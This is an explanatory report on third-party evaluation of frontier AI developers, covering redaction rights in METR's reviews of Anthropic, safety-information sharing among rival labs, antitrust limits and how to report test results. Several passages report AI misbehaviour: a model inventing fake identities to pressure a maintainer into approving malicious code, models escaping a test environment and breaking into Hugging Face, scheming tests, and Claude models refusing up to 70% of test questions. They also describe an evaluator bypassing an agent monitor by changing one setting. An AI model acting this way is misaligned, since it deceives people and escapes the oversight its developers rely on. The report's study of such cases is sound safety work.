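A developer's veto over publication can influence a report even if the developer never uses it, because evaluators who know their work can be blocked have a reason to soften it in advance. A report without redactions is therefore less reassuring if the developer held a veto.

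METR has reviewed Anthropic's work under more than one arrangement. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. METR could withhold its approval, but readers cannot tell which phrases came from Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it; Anthropic did neither. The METR reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback, none of which altered a conclusion.

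An evaluator can also check whether a developer had good reason to redact parts of its own report, which readers cannot judge without seeing the missing text. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. METR read drafts with and without the redactions and found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately.

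An outside reviewer's check of redactions is incomplete if the developer leaves evidence out without marking a redaction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal research tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, but gave only summaries of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says its reviewers had seen some of the underlying evidence through other work with the company. They did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

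### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest published study of a single developer shows the effect a redaction right can have. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. A passage from METR's report quoted by Mowshowitz also lists measures of training progress and forecasts for a future model.

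*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to them.

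METR estimated that the scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores rise as much in 12 months as they previously did in about 23 months, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the interval.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Under different assumptions, such as about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

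Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The published calculation alone is compatible with anything from a slight speed-up to almost a tripling, so the team's confidence in a figure near two must come partly from evidence that readers cannot see.

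METR said that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would need this material to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

Anthropic said it aimed to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's policy on scaling up AI safely, accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

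METR used its right to disclose redactions to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but readers can still tell which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.

Disclosing redactions does not help with questions the evaluator never gets to answer. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. An agreement that protects an evaluator's conclusions therefore has an important gap if it lets the company narrow the scope midway.

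METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The August report and the "factor of 2"

METR's access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa quotes both versions.

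METR used figures from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

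The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and the company's belief that the estimate was probably too high counts in its favour. But readers could not know how close the estimate was to two, or that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. Keeping methods from rivals is a weak justification for this omission, because publishing "roughly two" would have revealed almost nothing about how to train a model. The public would have learned from it that the company might already have passed a level it was publicly ruling out.

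Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it apparently allowed the private wording to appear. The public learned of the difference in November, about three months after the original report.

### How other agreements compare

The four companies covered in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice one week before the planned publication date and made minor edits after they commented.

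METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes other protections for the companies. Any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were omitted without a note.

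METR said that it objected to redactions only when it had strong reasons. It also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions but said that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

In May, METR reported that almost none of the missing information had mattered to its conclusions, but it chose which redactions to mention. In November, it told readers much more about the redactions, although Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

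On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations. Apollo planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), allow OpenAI to ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

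Apollo may also publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI against an employee's mistake or careless remark, but it also lets the company block publication of evidence that may be known only to its employees. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

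| Assessment | What the developer could do to the text | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Remove or anonymise non-public information, or withdraw silently | Which redactions it judged highly relevant |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Edit it, with METR approving the final version | That Anthropic could edit the summary |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Redact any part or block publication | That Anthropic made no redactions |
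| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | Remove any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Ask for the removal of confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions |

### What government institutes publish

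Government institutes test unreleased models too, and some of their results are public. In November 2024 the UK and US AI Safety Institutes (both since renamed) published a joint report on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one on OpenAI's o1. The reports covered biology, cybersecurity and software development, and compared each model's results with those of earlier models. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

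The public also learns about government tests from developers. Anthropic's own documents, for example, describe the short period the UK institute had to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities during one of the institute's tests to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

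### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the only practical way to examine some risks, because those risks depend on how a company runs its systems as well as on what a model can do.

In March 2026, in the first such assessment of an AI developer, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitor. Some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also reported a fault that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

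METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to investigate an incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but agreed to six so that the investigators could follow up on open questions. The investigators still could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from their report.

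In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic committed that month to hosting evaluators with continuing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise about access, though Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall short of it.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, as government inspectors are at American nuclear power plants. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. At least once a quarter, the evaluators would publish a detailed report with their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not yet carried out. The company would then publish how it planned to act on the recommendations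 and why it had rejected any. Serious problems would go to a senior employee and, if necessary, to the board.

An agreement could also allow for less than full disclosure. The company could announce only that an assessment had taken place, but the public might mistake participation for approval. An exit clause would instead let the company block publication of the findings, as long as the purpose and dates of the assessment became public. More companies might take part on those terms, but they could still withhold the findings, which readers most need to know.

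The proposal has drawbacks for both sides. Employees may speak less freely when evaluators are present, and a court may order an evaluator to hand over documents the company has shared. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope, and that evaluators wait for a set period before joining a company they have assessed. Such a waiting period would have addressed the conflict METR disclosed in November. However, few people have the necessary expertise, and long waiting periods could discourage them from becoming evaluators.

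Charnock and colleagues cite Amodei's proposed limits on redaction. A company could remove information that is legally privileged, confidential to a third party, or sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but it could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

These limits would probably have allowed most of the November redactions, since almost any detailed evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is commercially sensitive. They protect the evaluator's conclusion but do not ensure that the public sees the evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow redactions only to protect "critical interests" in areas such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only through a time-limited process. This standard is narrower, but its effect depends on who decides which interests are critical, which the letter does not specify.

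### Whether to publish the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and most of companies' safety claims are too vague to verify.

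One benefit is that companies can learn from each other. Legal and social barriers make it hard for rivals to exchange detailed information privately, so their employees read each other's public papers, system cards and risk reports. Cotra often hears from researchers who use these documents to solve practical safety problems but find too little detail in them.

Publication also brings in scientists who do not work for AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone else but gain less from faster progress than company employees do. Cotra expects safety standards to balance safety and speed differently if these scientists can help write them.

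Her third reason is that the public needs to judge the evaluators. If an organisation publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well or favoured the company. Scientists who can read the evidence and methods can identify weak work, which makes it harder for companies to hire friendly evaluators.

Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. METR, her employer, explained its methods in its report on the Hugging Face incident but did not include its prompts or code. Six weeks after her article, METR published the Anthropic assessment without most of its best evidence. By her third standard, readers can judge METR's calculation from benchmark scores but not how well it interpreted the other evidence.

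Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends starting with claims precise enough to test. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not attempted to subvert the company's intentions during internal use. A verdict on a specific claim is useful even with some of the evidence removed, because readers still know what the evaluator was checking. This approach works less well for a question such as how much AI is speeding up research, because the experts who have seen the data still disagree about what it means.

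Developers have a serious case for secrecy. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, including details of computing power and training. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions about risk on the public's behalf. The race models also give some support to the argument that publication could speed up rivals. In these models, public information can be dangerous if competitors are close and a small lead matters a great deal.

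That argument applies most strongly to training methods, which rivals can copy. Cotra's first reason concerns safety methods, such as how to monitor AI agents, and it would usually be good for rivals to use those. But much of the evidence that Anthropic removed concerned the speed and causes of progress. Hiding some of it may serve both Anthropic's commercial interest and the public interest, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the removal serves only the commercial interest.

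Later in November, OpenAI published data on how well successive models predicted text, which reveals something about its progress in training. This suggests that leading developers can sometimes disclose more, including internal measures of their progress. It does not show that Anthropic could have published its own evidence safely, because the two companies may be protecting different advantages.

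Where publication really would help rivals, a second evaluator or a government body could read the unredacted evidence in confidence. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body in especially serious cases. A confidential second review would check the first evaluator's judgement without informing competitors, but independent scientists would still have to trust both judgements.

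## Private sharing among rival developers and closed research groups

A developer that does not want to publish a result may still tell its rivals. Suppose a company finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. The same prompt may work on other companies' models, and publishing it would help attackers before anyone could fix the weakness. Since 2025 several of the largest American developers have had a formal channel for such warnings, and two of them have tested each other's models. Researchers at these developers also exchange drafts and talk to one another.

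### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI safety. In March 2025 all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share such information, according to the forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections. By May 2026 six companies were taking part: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

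The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards). Threats are attempts to access a model without authorisation or to manipulate it, and members can share details of the likely attackers. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

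Capability evaluations fall mainly under capabilities of concern, a category much narrower than the public debate about AI progress. It would cover a test showing that a new model can plan a serious cyberattack, but not a higher score on abstract puzzles. Evidence of how much AI speeds up a company's own research, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's November report, is harder to classify. It has some bearing on model autonomy, but the Forum's public examples do not include it.

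Companies that receive information may use it only for listed purposes, all related to safety or security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including better detection of attacks, safety evaluations, and synthetic training data that corrects a known safety gap. These limits are hard to enforce because a researcher who learns from a rival's biology test that a certain prompting method makes models much more capable cannot forget it when working on an ordinary product.

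The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used it to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or hacking that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May, the Forum added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

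Outsiders cannot check these statements because the agreement's text is not public. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum essay about unpublished work at AI companies, calls the agreement a step in the right direction but notes that it is unclear how binding it is. The Forum's 2026 updates do not give the number of exchanges, name a company that supplied a warning, or describe a fault fixed because of one. They also give no example of a member sharing a capability result, though the Forum says that members have shared the information the agreement covers. Members may therefore rarely share capability results, even if they exchange jailbreaks freely.

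Before the agreement took effect, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Both companies also published this material, so these early cases are weak evidence that members share results they would otherwise keep private.

In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale accounts for how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software flaws. A shared scale would help a company decide which of its rivals' warnings to deal with first, but there is no equivalent for capability results.

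### Warnings, reports and emergencies

People often use "information sharing" for several activities. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. The examples in the last row of the table below are hypothetical.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, usually before anything goes wrong | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
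| Direction | Among companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the harm and repairing the fault |
| Example | A developer warns its rivals that a new prompt defeats its safeguards | A developer tells a regulator that an attacker has used the prompt to cause serious damage | Engineers block the prompt and trace what the attacker did |

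The Forum wants the sharing of near misses and early warning signs to stay voluntary. Companies would share less if telling rivals about a problem created a legal duty to report it. This is a reasonable concern, but the arrangement also benefits the Forum's members, who would have fewer legal duties. Six companies could all learn that their models had a dangerous ability without any of them having to tell a government. The Forum says it is exploring how to share suitable information with government partners.

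The Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, could help some warnings spread more widely. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) describes rapid alert systems as essential, but the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and early signs of harm, including between AI companies. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. An alert system would need more than this, such as a definition of a serious incident, a deadline for warnings and a list of contacts.

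The membership is also patchy. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, while the Dutch government's list, from a day later, has nine of each. Only three of the Forum's six members are on either list: Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Mistral and Cohere signed but are not in the Forum. An alert system limited to the Paris signatories would therefore reach Mistral but miss Google, which Anthropic could warn through the Forum.

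### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published their findings simultaneously in late August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported their scores alongside those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its models to keep filters from interrupting the tests. OpenAI made few changes to its existing tests, which covered conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements and scheming (deceiving or working against the people in charge).

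The models differed most clearly in how they handled questions they might get wrong. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more false statements. OpenAI had turned off web browsing for the test. The models find such questions easy with browsing on, so the result mainly applies when they cannot look anything up.

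In its main jailbreak test, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which had often marked a polite redirection as compliance with a harmful request. Anthropic would have got the wrong impression if it had received only the raw score.

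To test for scheming, OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 artificial scenarios. In one, the model could get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The average scheming rates were all below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, and OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). VentureBeat reports that both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, generally resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models. Because the companies designed their tests separately, their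 agreement is stronger evidence than either set of tests alone.

The exchange is a limited guide to sharing capability results. Its tests mostly measured how the models tended to behave, not what they could do. They covered only models that were already public, and OpenAI had replaced some of its own with GPT-5 by the time the findings were published. A rival could have run many of the same tests through an ordinary customer account, though with the models' safeguards in place.

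Comparisons between the companies are also unreliable. OpenAI developed almost all its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Each company knew its own models better and wrote its own account of the results. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions.

*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, though both companies said this was unrelated to the exchange. The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange in 2026. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered several companies' internal models, which were not part of the 2025 exchange.

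### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak carries little legal risk, because the warning helps the recipient improve its product and doesn't involve prices or release dates. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, since customers would have to wait for something they could otherwise have bought. The risk of sharing a capability result from an unreleased model is somewhere in between, because the result may be a safety warning, but competitors could also learn from it how good the next product will be.

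The legal argument intensified in September 2026. Nine days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The accusation does not prove that the companies had an agreement, but it gives company lawyers good reason to ask how a court would view a private exchange of test results.

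AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, questioned the companies' sincerity because they were also asking for more safety regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

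This dispute is mainly about developers slowing down together, a much larger step than exchanging warnings. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over exemptions suggests. He points to several existing routes with different degrees of legal protection and official oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented its contributors with a similar position, that the courts' existing principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation.

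The Forum's experience supports Miller, because its members have exchanged information for more than a year without a special exemption. The law probably limits what companies share more than it stops them from sharing. Lawyers can more easily approve a fixed list of topics in advance than an open conversation between two research teams about how their next models are doing.

A narrower change in the law might help. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt AI developers that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). How much the bill would help developers share capability results would depend on whether "threat information" includes a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused.

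### Secrecy, reputation and reciprocity

Even where an exchange is legal, a company may have commercial reasons to avoid it. A test that reveals a model's weakness may also reveal how the company trains it. Safety methods can also be commercially valuable, since customers prefer reliable models and a company that already meets strict standards would gain from tighter regulation. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls withholding such work for commercial gain "safety hoarding". Its writer presents this as a possibility and thinks ordinary reasons, such as the effort of writing a paper, probably explain most unpublished safety work.

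The best direct evidence that companies hoard safety information comes from another industry. In an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people working on self-driving cars said their companies were reluctant to share crash data because they treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

Accounts from AI companies differ on how freely they publish research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to extreme risks, but that colleagues might meet more resistance to publishing than he had. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met such resistance on several projects. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some Google DeepMind papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and that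 former researchers said the company had become wary of helping competitors or making its Gemini models look bad.

These accounts concern publication, and sharing results privately would remove only some of the obstacles. A company that fears embarrassing headlines could warn its rivals in confidence, but confidentiality would not give a company a reason to share its methods if it wants to be known as the safest.

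The Forum's agreement is voluntary, and the public descriptions mention no duty to give as much as one receives. Companies that test their models thoroughly will find more problems to report, and a company that tests little can collect their warnings while contributing almost nothing. Sharing can still be worthwhile if a disaster at one company would damage all of them, for example by turning the public against AI. That is a good reason to share a jailbreak but a weaker reason to share a capability result, which may encourage a rival to speed up.

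In Ding's model of safety warnings, confidential reports reduced accidents because they reached defenders without alerting a competitor. Members of the Forum are both defenders and competitors, so confidential reports among them may not have the same benefit.

Cotra writes that people have tried to set up private sharing of evidence between companies and that "it's very difficult in practice". She is well placed to know, but she does not name the attempt or describe what went wrong. Her account need not contradict the Forum's more positive one, because she is discussing detailed evidence about how companies keep AI under control. Rivals would need that evidence to copy one another's methods, and it is much harder to share than a list of jailbreaks.

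### Drafts, talks and closed groups

Published work contains evidence of some exchanges between individual researchers. In its report on the 2025 tests, OpenAI responded to Anthropic's findings about OpenAI's models. The two companies released their reports simultaneously, so OpenAI must have seen at least some of those findings in advance. The same report mentions a paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, written by researchers from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees of rival companies presumably worked on a shared draft before it was published.

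Senior staff also talk in private. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had discussed a joint standards body before Amodei's public call in September. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, then said publicly that OpenAI had been working with the other two for several weeks.

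Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies planned to model the body on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Lehane's statement confirms that the companies were talking but does not show that they exchanged test results.

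The Forum's workspace is the best documented of the invitation-only workspaces, though outsiders know only the general kinds of material in it. Even less is known about closed chat groups. There seems to be no first-hand account from a named source of a group in which employees of rival developers trade unpublished capability results. Such groups may well exist, but outsiders can't say how many there are or how much influence they have.

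### What privacy gains and loses

Confidentiality lets people describe problems they could not safely publish. The Forum plans to distribute some safety tools it considers too sensitive to release publicly, and learning about a jailbreak is most useful to other developers before attackers know of it. Private exchange can also be faster than a company's publication process. Someone reading a draft can point out a mistake while it is still easy to fix, such as a faulty grader that makes one company's models look worse than another's.

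Private sharing leaves out smaller developers and nearly all independent researchers. They may repeat work that a large company has already finished, or neglect an obvious question because they assume someone in the group is studying it. The Forum intends to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would help those developers but not independent researchers. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that exclusion may have one advantage, since a company that cannot use its rivals' methods has to build its own safety team, which may understand the methods better. That advantage would matter little if the company released a dangerous model in the meantime.

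Private results are also harder to correct. An employee might tell three friends that an unreleased model solved 80% of a difficult benchmark, without mentioning that this was the best of many attempts. Someone who hears the figure from all three may think it has three independent sources. If the employee later finds an error, the correction may reach the friends but not the people they told. A mistaken belief that a rival is far ahead can make a company take more risks.

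Conversations usually leave no record either. After an accident, investigators may want to know whether the developer had been warned and how it responded. The Forum could keep a dated log of warnings and publish a yearly count for each of its three categories, along with the typical time members took to act. Those figures would show whether members exchange capability results at all, without helping attackers.

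## Publishing a result: what to report, what to withhold and whom to warn first

A public report lets people outside a company or a closed group check a result and act on it, but they need to know how the testers got the score. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, an online collection of benchmark results, 78% of the results leave out at least one detail of the test setup. The most common omissions are the limit on the length of the model's answers and the settings that control how it picks its words. Testers also leave some details out on purpose, because a full account of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker or spoil the test.

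### From a measurement to a public report

The work begins before the test, because evaluators who decide afterwards what counts as a worrying score can fit the interpretation to the result. A careful evaluator would take roughly these steps:

1. Write down what the test is for and which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and give a copy to someone outside the team.
2. Record the exact model version, its safeguards, the prompts, the tools and the computing budget.
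3. Run the test, read a sample of the transcripts and correct any grading mistakes.
4. Calculate the uncertainty and compare the score with people's performance on the same questions.
5. Sort the details into those anyone may read, those for trusted experts, and those for the people who can fix a problem.
6. Warn the developer about any dangerous weakness, along with other developers whose models may share it, and agree on a publication date.
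7. Send out the draft for factual review, with a deadline, and note what the reviewers changed.
8. Publish the report with its limitations, funding and conflicts of interest, and keep the withheld material so that someone can check it later.

For a harmless test of a public model, the fifth and sixth steps may take minutes. The first step is easy to skip under time pressure, and nobody can do it honestly once they know the score.

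### What a reader needs to judge a score

The Canadian government's guidance on this subject is *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, the federal department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It applies to every kind of evaluator, including developers, government bodies and independent researchers. ISED recommends that evaluators be as open as they can by default, and that they state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It expects more disclosure for systems that could do more harm.

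In practice, a reader needs the following details.

| What to report | How readers can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | An early version may be weaker than the released one, and a model that refuses a question may still know the answer |
| Elicitation | A low score may come from poor prompts or a small computing budget |
| Number of tasks and attempts | The best of ten attempts looks the same as a single attempt |
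| Answer format and grading | Choosing one correct option is easier than finding all of them |
| Human comparison | The "experts" may have worked outside their field or taken a harder version |
| Uncertainty | A small gap between two models may be luck |
| Who paid and who gave access | The evaluator may depend on the company it is judging |
| Who reviewed the draft | A reviewer may have changed the wording or removed evidence |

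Suppose an evaluator posts this about an invented model: "Heron 3 beats PhD biologists, scoring 71% on our lab-protocol test." An adequate version would be longer:

> We tested whether Heron 3 can find mistakes in molecular biology protocols, a skill that could help an untrained person do laboratory work. We used a copy of the 4 March release that the developer had trained not to refuse requests. It could reason at length but could not search the web. We spent 30 hours improving our prompts on 40 practice questions. The model then answered 200 other multiple-choice questions once each and got 142 right, or 71% (95% confidence interval: 64% to 77%). Twelve biologists with doctorates answered the same 200 questions with web access and averaged 66%. Before the test, we decided that a score below 50% would be strong evidence that the model lacks this skill. It scored higher, so we cannot rule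 the skill out. We did not test whether the model could guide someone through real laboratory work. A charity paid for the study, and the developer gave us free access. The developer read a draft for five days. We removed one sentence about training at its request, and our conclusions did not change.

The fuller report undermines the original claim. The biologists' average falls within the model's confidence interval, so the evaluator has not shown that the model is better than the biologists. The comparison is also uneven because only the biologists could search the web.

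The confidence interval shows how far the score might move if the evaluator repeated the test with different questions of the same kind. One common way to calculate it is the Wilson formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a range of 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers would have a range of 79% to 92%, so the two ranges overlap heavily.

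Overlapping error bars do not by themselves show whether two models differ, because both may have answered the same questions, and their answers can then be compared question by question. Suppose the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more. If the two were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same model one time in eight, so this result is still only weak evidence of a real difference.

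### A standard for chemical and biological tests

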